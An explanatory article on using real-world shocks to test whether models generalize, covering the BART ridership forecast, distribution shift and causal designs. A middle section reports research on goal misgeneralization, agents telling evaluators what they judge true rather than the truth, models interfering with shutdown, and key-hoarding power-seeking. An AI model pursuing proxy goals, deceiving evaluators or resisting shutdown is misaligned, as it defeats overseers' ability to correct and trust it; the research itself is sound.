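# Using real-world exogenous shocks to test whether learned AI behavior generalizes

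## Why an unplanned event can test a model

Researchers can test a model trained on past data by comparing its performance before and after an exogenous shock, an abrupt change in the world that neither they nor the model's makers arranged, such as a pandemic, a power cut, a new law or a market crash. This is useful because makers usually test a model on data much like the data it learned from, and a good score there doesn't show what the model will do once conditions differ. Economists tested statistical models this way long before anyone tried it on neural networks. One of their cases, a railway forecast from the 1970s, illustrates most parts of the method, including its difficulties.

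### The BART forecast

Around 1970, planners mostly forecast urban travel with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones is proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. These models are of little use for predicting who will ride a railway that does not exist yet. The economist Daniel McFadden proposed modeling individual travelers instead, using data on their trips to estimate how heavily each minute of driving, walking or waiting, and each cent of cost, counts against an option. As McFadden recalls in Access Magazine, the next step was to find "a natural experiment" that would give the approach an "acid test", by forecasting demand for an entirely new kind of transport. San Francisco's electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), was then under construction.

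McFadden's team surveyed travelers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and went back to the same people in 1975, when the trains were running. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, and it carried 6.2 percent. The official 1973 forecast was about 15 percent, which McFadden attributes to loose gravity-model arithmetic and "a dollop of BART boosterism". Melvin Webber, who worked on Berkeley's wider study of the railway's effects, reports in the same issue of Access Magazine that BART itself first forecast 258,500 riders for 1975 but carried 131,400.

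How can a model forecast the use of something no one in its data has ever used? McFadden's gives each option i a value vᵢ, a weighted sum of its time, cost and other attributes, and turns the values into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The ratio of the probabilities of choosing car and bus stays the same whatever other options are available, because both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, which cancels. This makes BART easy to add. The analyst calculates its value from timetables, fares and walking distances, using the weights learned from cars and buses, and adds one term to the sum. But according to the background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which McFadden shared, the assumption of a constant ratio is unlikely to hold when the new option closely resembles an existing one. A train that runs alongside a bus route should draw mostly bus riders,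 but the formula predicts that it will draw the same proportion of drivers as of bus riders.

Train (1977), a member of the Berkeley project, published a much less favorable comparison in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*. Train fitted a model of this type to data on 771 workers from before BART opened, who could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. Train then kept the model's 22 coefficients fixed and applied it to a sample of workers from after the opening, who could also use BART in three ways.

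| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19 | 59.53 |
| Carpool | 20.95 | 21.57 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.37 | 10.71 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53 | 0.63 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94 | 5.20 |

The three BART rows add up to 12.3 percent predicted and 6.8 percent actual, so this version's forecast was nearly double the actual figure. There is some reason not to rely on the famous, nearly exact forecast of 6.3 percent, because McFadden's account does not give the specification behind it and Train mentions that it was hard to get "reasonable" forecasts from these models at all. McFadden does not rely on it much either. He says the team was "right for the wrong reasons", since it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many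 would keep using buses.

Train looked for the causes of the error. Two alternative models that dropped the assumption about fixed odds still overpredicted total transit use, by 35 and 22 percent compared with the original's 37, so that assumption explained at most part of the error. Another cause was that walking to BART had some feature that no earlier option had. In a model fitted to the later sample, people weighed minutes of riding, waiting and walking about the same for trains as for buses, yet they avoided walking to BART more than those minutes could explain. With that option removed, the forecast share for BART reached by car was 5.29 percent, against an actual 5.23. The last cause was bad data. Train's team had built its 1975 transit network by cutting back a simulation of the one planned for 1980 without correcting the walking times, which made people in the later sample appear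 to live much closer to bus stops than they did.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

In machine learning terms, Train's 771 workers are training data, the cases a model learns from, and the later sample is test data, the cases used to score it. Researchers usually draw both from one pool. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) observe in *WILDS* that most of the field's widely used datasets assume training and test sets from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases with the same relation between inputs and outcomes. They built *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, to depart from this practice. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. It arises whenever a hospital adopts a tumor detector that learned from other hospitals' slides.

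The joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y in training, p(x, y), factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts from p to a later distribution q by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but their relation to the outcome stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The objects in the road are the same, but the contrast and brightness are different.

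Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, q(y) ≠ p(y), while cases with a given outcome look the same as before, q(x|y) = p(x|y). For a hospital model that predicts deaths, this happens when a larger share of patients die. Label shift does not always lower performance. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports a model whose performance rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the shift made deaths and survivals more evenly balanced than in the training data.

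Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), even if the inputs look the same. Suppose a government raises the income limit for a benefit. Officials might then approve the same application in April that they would have refused in March.

Under covariate shift, a model that has learned the right relation can stay accurate, so a drop in its score counts against what it learned. Under concept shift, however, the old relation no longer holds, and even a model that had learned it perfectly would do worse. Real events rarely involve only one type of shift. BART brought new inputs, outcomes that no training case contained, and, for people on foot, a different relation between measured travel time and choice. *The Silent Problem* (2022), a review of failing models, describes the pandemic as a severe case of both input change and concept shift, in which the relations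 between predictors and targets changed almost immediately.

### Why "outside the model" is not enough

In the sense that suits this method, a natural experiment is a study that takes an event the researcher did not arrange and uses it as if it were an experimental treatment. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, finds at least three meanings of the term. The strictest requires an actual lottery run by someone else, as when Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who four. A looser one includes cases like Copenhagen's, where officials picked four of fifteen districts to try out local administration, provided the researcher can argue that the choice was "as if" random. The loosest covers any comparison of a treated group with an untreated one. Under Titiunik's own definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment,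 does not know its probabilities, and can point to some external factor that makes it a matter of chance. On this view, a natural experiment differs in kind from a randomized trial, and calling it a near-trial is misleading. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, require only that an event outside the researcher's control divide a population into more and less exposed groups.

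Everyone in this debate wants the event to come from outside. The economist Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, argues that people routinely mistake this for a stronger property. A variable is *external* if nothing in the system under study causes it. It is *exogenous* if it is also unrelated to everything else that moves the outcome, the leftover influences that a regression collects in its error term. Deaton's running example is an economist who wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities:

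poverty = γ + θ·(has a station) + v

An earthquake that destroys some train stations is external, because neither poverty nor station-building caused it. But it also makes people poorer in ways unrelated to trains, and those effects are part of the error term, v. Attributing the whole rise in poverty to the lost stations therefore gives the wrong value for θ, the effect of stations on poverty. Deaton makes the same criticism of research on foreign aid that used an indicator for Egypt as a source of outside variation, because Egypt receives a lot of American aid under the Camp David accords. Egypt's growth did not cause Camp David, but being Egypt surely affects growth in ways other than through American aid.

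The same problem arises when the outcome is a model's score instead of poverty. Suppose a hospital's risk model starts to perform badly in the month a new virus arrives. The virus is clearly external to the model, but attributing the decline to unfamiliar patients also requires assuming that nothing else affecting the score changed that month, such as which tests the staff ordered or how they recorded deaths. The BART study had this problem. Train's equations had no influence on the railway's opening, but incorrect walking times also affected the comparison between the periods before and after it.

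No statistical test can establish that an event is exogenous, because researchers assume exogeneity before they begin the analysis. Deaton points out that economists commonly check whether different sources of outside variation give the same answer, but these sources can agree even when all of them are invalid. Titiunik is somewhat more hopeful, and argues that an outside event at least gives an objective, though untestable, reason for the assumption, and that it separates "before" from "after" sharply enough for researchers to try to falsify some of their assumptions. On either view, researchers need to know a good deal about the hospital or market in question, as well as the model.

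An exogenous shock is an abrupt change whose cause and timing are unrelated to the model and to how well it was performing. This definition requires more than externality but does not meet Deaton's full standard. In each study, researchers must still argue that the shock affected the score only through the route that interests them.

### Conditions an event must meet

The change has to be abrupt. During a slow change, developers retrain the model, users learn its quirks, and populations age, and no one can separate their effects afterwards.

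The event also needs a date, which can be hard to determine. Craig and colleagues cite a guided busway in Cambridgeshire that people used before it officially opened, and research on whether the debate over Barbados's tax on sugary drinks had itself discouraged buyers. If people respond early, a "before" period that ends on the official date already contains some of the effect.

The event and anything close to it must be absent from training, or the test may measure recall. Novelty is a matter of degree. No one in Train's first sample had ridden BART, but all of them had opinions about walking and waiting, and the forecast could only be as good as the overlap between those experiences and a BART trip.

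The event must also be unrelated to the model's past performance. If a hospital changes its admission rules because its model performed terribly one month, the model's results will probably improve the next month whatever the new rules are, since terrible months are usually partly bad luck.

Finally, the shock has to change the model's inputs or the meaning of its outputs. If it changes neither, a steady score is not evidence of robustness. Even a shock that affects the model may show only that performance fell. These conditions are not enough to distinguish lost competence from goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal.

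In *Natural experiments in the built environment*, Bauman and Crane (2026) count both new policies and catastrophic weather as natural experiments. The range of events that could test a model is at least as wide. Four kinds come up most often, and none meets every condition well.

| Kind of event | Abrupt, with a clear date | Absent from training | Unrelated to the model's record | Reaches inputs or outputs |
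|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Very good, often to the minute | Mixed: small outages are routine | Good, unless the model's own system failed | Uneven |
| Pandemic | Fair: onset varies by place | Good for the first wave | Very good | Very good, by many routes at once |
| Policy change | Good on paper, blurred by anticipation | Good if the rule is really new | Depends on why officials acted | Good, often by redefining the outcome |
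| Market break | Good | Mixed: older crashes may be in the data | Doubtful where models trade | Very good |

Outages have the best timing for a before-and-after comparison, and the return of service allows a second one. However, an outage that cuts off all of a model's inputs tests how it handles missing data, which is useful but a narrower test than how it performs when the world changes.

Pandemics, by contrast, are strong shocks but make it hard to isolate a cause. Forecasting models did not cause COVID-19, and hardly any model in use in early 2020 had been trained on data from anything like it. But the virus changed patients, staffing, shopping and travel at the same time, and few places were unaffected and could serve as a comparison group to indicate what would have happened without it.

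With a policy change the researcher can often read in the text of the rule just what changed, and for whom. *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024), a record of discussions among medical AI researchers, lists hospital policy alongside new diseases as a source of sudden shifts. But officials announce policies in advance, and they sometimes act because existing predictions have failed, so the reason for a change needs checking before its date is any use. (Researchers can also stage a shift of this kind, by keeping one policy period out of the training data.)

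Of the four kinds of event, market breaks are the least clearly independent of the model being tested. A trading model is part of the market it predicts, and if many similar models sell at once, their selling contributes to the crash. The same crash may still be a good test of a model whose outputs don't move prices, such as a loan-default forecaster used on a small scale.

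## When a shock can reveal what a model is pursuing

Capability failure and goal misgeneralization can cause similar-looking falls in a model's score after a shock. In a capability failure, the model no longer acts competently and instead gets stuck or picks actions more or less at random. In goal misgeneralization, the model competently pursues the wrong goal. This is usually a proxy goal, which led to the same actions as the intended goal during training but doesn't in every situation.

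Capability failures and failures from pursuing the wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a model that plans using learned forecasts of what each action will lead to and learned estimates of how rewarding each outcome is. Better forecasts should reduce its capability failures. But if the reward estimates are biased, better forecasts make the model more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes.

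### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which varied a great deal but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without training it further.

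The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in all 100,000 levels, so the reward favored neither, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

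Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result with a different training algorithm. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. The original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had mostly been bumping into coins by accident. In Langosco's version, the agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent blind to it would have, which suggests that "go right" is a good but maybe incomplete summary of what it learned.

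### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give this kind of situation an exact form. Let R be the true goal and R′ the proxy, each a rule that assigns rewards. A policy π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and V(π, θ; R) is the total reward that π can expect in level θ under goal R, with later rewards counting for less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

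argmax_π V(π, θ; R′) ⊆ argmax_π V(π, θ; R)

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy π that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true score by more than an amount C:

V(π, θ; R) < max V(·, θ; R) − C

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is one in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was zero.

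Training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that is perfect for the proxy in deployment but loses more than βC of the true score there. For example, with α = 0.001, β = 0.4 and C = 0.5, following the proxy lowers the true score by at most 0.001 in training, which is easy to miss, and by more than 0.2 in deployment. The theorem establishes that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it will.

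One proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the reward the best policy would have gotten. A second program, the adversary, finds levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse in a maze runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also scores within ε of the best on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

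With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in two of three maze games pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing; in the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The strongest regret-based method, given exact regret values, avoided the failure in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But when it had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

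All of this assumes that developers can generate the distinguishing situations and score them correctly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can do this in a maze game, but hardly anyone who trained a scheduling or lending model in 2019 was generating pandemic scenarios. When developers have left such situations out of training, a real shock could provide evidence they don't already have.

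### Large shocks and telling ones

A shock tests a model's goals only if the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different actions under it. The size of the shock is a poor guide to whether they would.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before COVID-19 to arrange the social life of a user named Alice, who always met her friends in restaurants. Its training fits "schedule meetings where Alice prefers" and "schedule meetings in restaurants" equally well. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls, so the two goals now lead to different bookings. Suppose instead that a citywide blackout closes the restaurants and cuts off video calls. This is a huge shock to Alice's social life, but the assistant would cancel under either goal, so its behavior doesn't show which one it learned. If Alice sprains an ankle and wants friends to come over, the assistant's next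 booking is strong evidence of which goal it learned, even though almost nothing in the world has changed.

Suppose, for illustration, that two candidate goals imply different behavior in 0.1 percent of ordinary episodes and 40 percent of episodes during a shock. Fifty shocked episodes would then include about 20 that could distinguish the goals, whereas a researcher would need about 20,000 ordinary episodes to get as many. If the goals implied different behavior in only 0.1 percent of shocked episodes too, the same fifty would most likely include none that could distinguish them, however far the model's score fell.

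The other 30 shocked episodes can also show whether the model is still competent under the new conditions. The same action is best under both goals in these episodes, so doing well in them doesn't depend on which goal the model has.

Ordinary data does have an advantage over data from a shock. A busy system may handle 20,000 episodes in a day, and the 20 in which the possible goals recommend different actions probably come from unrelated circumstances, whereas 20 such cases from a shock share a cause. But the ordinary cases are hard to find because someone has to work out what each goal would recommend, case by case. This is far easier when a dated event has made the goals recommend different actions in a way the researcher can describe.

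### Evidence that a failure is one of goals

Before classifying a failure as goal misgeneralization, a researcher needs evidence that the model stayed competent and that its errors point in a consistent direction. The researcher should also have named the proxy before seeing the data.

Competence is the easiest of these to show in a game. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner smoothly around every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than a random policy. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at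 least after a little tuning. This rules out many failures during outages, since a model that has lost its inputs may be unable to do the right thing whatever its goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. They compare how well two kinds of explanation account for an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The agent formula treats the path as the result of seeking some reward R, while the device formula treats it as the result of a fixed rule d that turns observations into moves without aiming at anything. The weights η express how plausible each reward or rule is before the path is observed. If the true reward is low but the agent explanation fits better on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 99.99 percent probability of "agent" to paths that went reliably to the goal's old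 location, and about 7 percent to paths that wandered at random. In large environments, the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and sensible weights are hard to choose.

Outside games, it can be unclear whether a model has retained its competence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that tended to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The classifier could be described as detecting rulers competently or detecting cancer incompetently. It therefore helps to measure competence on cases where the goals agree, like the 30 episodes above.

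A consistent direction means that the errors serve some particular alternative. Langosco's team trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, so it was following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such preferences on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then watched each one choose between two objects in 276 unfamiliar pairings. For each agent they gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

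P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(A) − score(B))))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in the rest with 89.73 percent accuracy, though nothing in training had required preferences this orderly. This is encouraging for the method because it shows that agents far from their training data can still behave as if they have stable goals, although these were small networks in toy mazes. But Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over color, while Langosco's did the opposite, and goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later one. So a researcher can't safely guess the proxy from the type of model alone.

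A model can also consistently act in line with the proxy without pursuing it. Suppose the model takes the action that best serves the proxy in 18 of the 20 telling cases above. If a model with the intended goal would make this mistake 10 percent of the time, independently in each case, the probability of at least 18 mistakes would be less than one in a trillion. But the mistakes may not be independent, since one broken input could easily cause all 18.

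This is one reason to name the proxy and its predictions in advance. Almost any run of errors looks purposeful to someone who can choose the purpose afterwards. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) describes a related mistake called circular analysis. Researchers adjust a test scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, see less misbehavior, and conclude that the model was protecting itself. But they had selected an extreme result, and the next one would probably have been milder even with the threat in place, as with the hospital model's terrible month. Researchers make much the same mistake when they search a model's history for its strangest week and then look for a shock to explain it.

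Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions beforehand, then varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models. They expected more unsanctioned behavior when a model was given a goal or when its goal conflicted with what people wanted. Where these changes had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. The models' motives were still uncertain, because some of the largest effects came from models that failed to send an email as instructed, often because they were asking the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a conflict.

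The feedback in training must also have been correct, because otherwise the model may simply have learned what its developers rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that provided detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspected that it had learned "be informative" instead of "be informative unless this is harmful". But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may well have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

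### One shock fits many goals

One objection is that behavior under a single shock never identifies a single goal. If Alice's assistant keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic, its goal may be to book restaurants, to repeat last year's diary, or to favor places that take online bookings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the general problem. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior, but in any one environment, infinitely many reward functions may make the observed behavior optimal.

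Their answer is to watch the same agent in several environments. Write K(E, π) for the set of reward functions under which behavior π is optimal in environment E. After n environments, only the functions in all of the sets remain:

K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ)

They illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or a square y along the way is rewarding too, but less so. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is rewarding, and the distances show roughly how much. If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of possible states and ε is the precision wanted. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that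 just two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness.

Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards remains no matter how many environments researchers observe it in. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behavior, and an agent indifferent to all outcomes might behave in any way the researchers observe. Amin and Singh reasonably regard the choice of units as unimportant.

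CoinRun provides a small example of narrowing down what an agent is pursuing. The agent's behavior with a moved coin fits both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favors "go right". However, the part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. It had learned a different proxy from the part that chose moves, so the agent had no single goal to identify.

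*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions that behavioral experiments need to identify a goal even in principle: the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximizes its reward perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Real shocks fall far short of the last two conditions, because nobody chooses the shocks and it is uncertain whether the model will still perform well in them. A more realistic aim is to rule out candidate goals. This requires different kinds of shocks, since a second wave of the same pandemic mostly rules out goals that the first wave had already ruled out. For Alice's assistant, a failure of the online booking system would be more informative. The model must also stay frozen from one shock to the next, because retraining may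 change its goal.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always right. Training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would judge true, and that answers just as an honest agent would during training. The theorem doesn't rule out a later event that makes the two agents' answers differ. One of the paper's examples is an AI weather reporter whose station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the evaluators relied on the gauge without knowing it had jammed, an honest agent that did know would report its best guess about the wind, while the other agent would answer "no wind".

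### Whether the "actual" goal matters

Much of this may not matter if misalignment is judged by behavior. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization entirely by behavior, without requiring that a model represent a goal or want to pursue one. Hadshar observes that the known examples show only this behavioral kind, since nobody could look inside the systems to see which goal, if any, they had learned. But Hadshar also raises the possibility that the distinction between behavior and internal goals is misplaced, because a capable system that reliably acts as though it has the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside.

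The reason for a system's behavior matters for predicting what the system will do in the next shock, even if that reason seems not to matter for deciding whether to switch it off. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely interferes with being shut down. It may care little about its own survival, or it may just be reluctant to interfere with procedures people have set up. Both explanations fit its past behavior, but they imply different behavior when something that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure threatens the model.

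All the examples of goal misgeneralization in Hadshar's 2023 review came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and the review found no real-world harm from it. Hadshar suggests that systems may have to become more goal-directed before the problem appears, and that a model with a badly wrong goal often performs too poorly for anyone to deploy it.

The evidence has changed less than one might expect, despite the 2026 incidents in which language models acted on real outside systems during tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its illustration. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no existing example is nearly as severe as catastrophic scenarios require, and that many depend on very simple systems. In one example, an agent from Langosco's experiments was rewarded only for opening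 chests but hoarded keys once they were plentiful. The paper points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and that training on a wider range of situations should make such errors rarer and milder.

The point about severity is fair, but the one about explanation is weaker, because a model that can describe the right action may still not take it. The sphere-visiting agent received its penalties as an input and followed the wrong partner anyway. Wider training does help, as placing 2 percent of the coins at random did, but only with features that vary in the training data. Shah and colleagues list some that have hardly varied, such as the absence of a major world war and cheap clean water in rich countries. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of these fixed features lead to goal misgeneralization when they change. Developers can vary some of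 them in simulation, but so far they can test the others only when those features change in the real world.

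## How the comparison is built

To measure how a shock affected a model's performance, researchers have to estimate how the model would have scored without the shock. They can use the model's earlier scores, its scores in places the shock missed, or both. Even then, a rise in error may only mean that the cases became harder, so researchers also need a measure of how well any model could have done on those cases.

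Suppose 40 hospitals use a model to predict which new patients will need intensive care. In March, a new virus reaches 20 of them. The researchers record how often the model is wrong and compare its error rate with that of a reference model of the same type. They refit the reference model for each group of hospitals in each period, fitting it on some of the patients and scoring it on the rest. The error rates below are invented.

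| Model and hospitals | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, affected hospitals | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Frozen model, unaffected hospitals | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Reference, affected hospitals | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| Reference, unaffected hospitals | 9 | 11 | +2 |

### Decisions to make before looking at the scores

The researchers start with a frozen model, whose weights, thresholds and instructions stay the same throughout. If the hospitals had lowered the model's alarm threshold in April, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change in error came from the virus. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity, which is how confidently researchers can attribute a change to the cause they name. Its 33 guidelines cover trials that randomly give some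 people access to AI and exclude natural experiments, but much of the advice applies to both.

Researchers can also use old data to recreate a model frozen at an earlier date. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) repeatedly trained models on records up to a certain date from six sources of medical data, then tested them on every later period. This shows how a model from that date would have performed later, even if no hospital ever used it. Such tests seem to be rare. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning and health took time into account when evaluating models.

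Next, the researchers choose the outcome measure and write down the failure they expect. The same guidelines recommend registering the measure before collecting data, keeping it the same throughout, and hiding from graders which condition each answer came from. If the shock was unforeseen, researchers can still register their plan before looking at the scores from after the shock. In the hospital example, they might predict that the model will miss seriously ill young patients because it learned that the young are rarely at risk. More false alarms among old patients would not support that prediction, even if they raised the error rate just as much.

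The date of the shock should come from something other than the scores, such as each hospital's first confirmed case. Small changes to the date can change the result a lot. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* dates a break in the country's anemia trend to 2017 and estimates that the rate in 2024 was 1.4 percentage points below what the earlier trend implied. When the researchers moved the break to 2016 or 2018, the 2024 rate was 0.4 or 1.4 points above the trend.

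If hospitals changed their routines before their first case, the researchers should move the start date of the shock earlier. Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that an early date needn't bias the result if the method estimates a separate effect for each period, because the estimated effects will be near zero in the periods before the real shock.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series needs only the affected sites. The researcher fits a line to the scores from before the shock, extends it, and measures how far the later scores are from it. The usual equation, as in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, is

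Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the error rate in month t, T is the month of the shock, and Dₜ is 0 before the shock and 1 from then on. The trend before the shock has slope β₁, the shock makes the error rate jump by β₂ and changes the slope by β₃, and εₜ is noise. Setting Dₜ to 0 from month T on gives an estimate of what the error rate would have been without the shock.

Comparing scores after the shock with the earlier trend assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the scores at the same time. If the model's error at the affected hospitals had been flat at 10 percent for a year and then rose to 18 percent, the estimated effect of the virus would be 8 points. But if error also rose by 2 points at hospitals the virus never reached, the estimate would include those 2 points.

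*Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* advises researchers to decide from prior assumptions whether to model a jump, a change of slope or both. A power cut should cause a jump, whereas a slowly spreading disease might mostly change the slope. Estimating both slopes takes at least two measurements on each side of the shock, according to *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, but a useful estimate needs many more.

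A study of breast examinations in Bangladesh shows how imprecise the method can be. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* had at most 14 months of data from before March 2020. After adjusting for the time of year and for correlation between neighboring months, it estimated that the number of examinations jumped by 14,416 that month. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 7,438 to a rise of 36,269.

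### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at unaffected sites from the change at affected ones:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

For the frozen model, this is (18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 points. The method dates from the 1840s, and *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences. It requires *parallel trends*, meaning that without the shock, the average score would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups can start at different levels. The method also requires that the affected sites did not react to the shock before its recorded date.

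Whether trends are parallel depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting level. Suppose error had risen from 20 to 24 percent at the unaffected hospitals and from 10 to 18 percent at the affected ones. If the researchers assumed that error at the affected hospitals would have risen by the same 4 points anyway, the estimated effect would be 4 points. If they assumed it would have risen by the same proportion, a fifth, to 12 percent, the estimate would be 6 points. The scale is another choice to make in advance.

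The result is an average for the affected sites and may not apply to the others. It also depends on whether the researchers average over sites or people. In the expansion of US public health insurance that Baker and colleagues study, California had 5.4 percent of the counties in the first large group of states to expand, but 27.7 percent of the adults. If the virus mostly hit large hospitals, the model's average error per hospital may differ a lot from its average error per patient.

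### Event studies with different onset dates

A virus rarely reaches 20 hospitals on the same day. An event study lines up the scores by the number of months before or after each site's own onset. For site i in month t, with onset in month Tᵢ, the basic equation is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ βᵣ · 1[t − Tᵢ = r] + eᵢₜ, with r = −1 left out of the sum

The term αᵢ allows each site its own usual error rate, λₜ covers whatever affects all sites in a given calendar month, and eᵢₜ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when site i is r months from its onset and 0 otherwise. Each βᵣ is therefore the effect r months after onset, relative to the last month before onset. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that when all affected sites have the same onset date, each βᵣ is a difference-in-differences between the last month before onset and month r.

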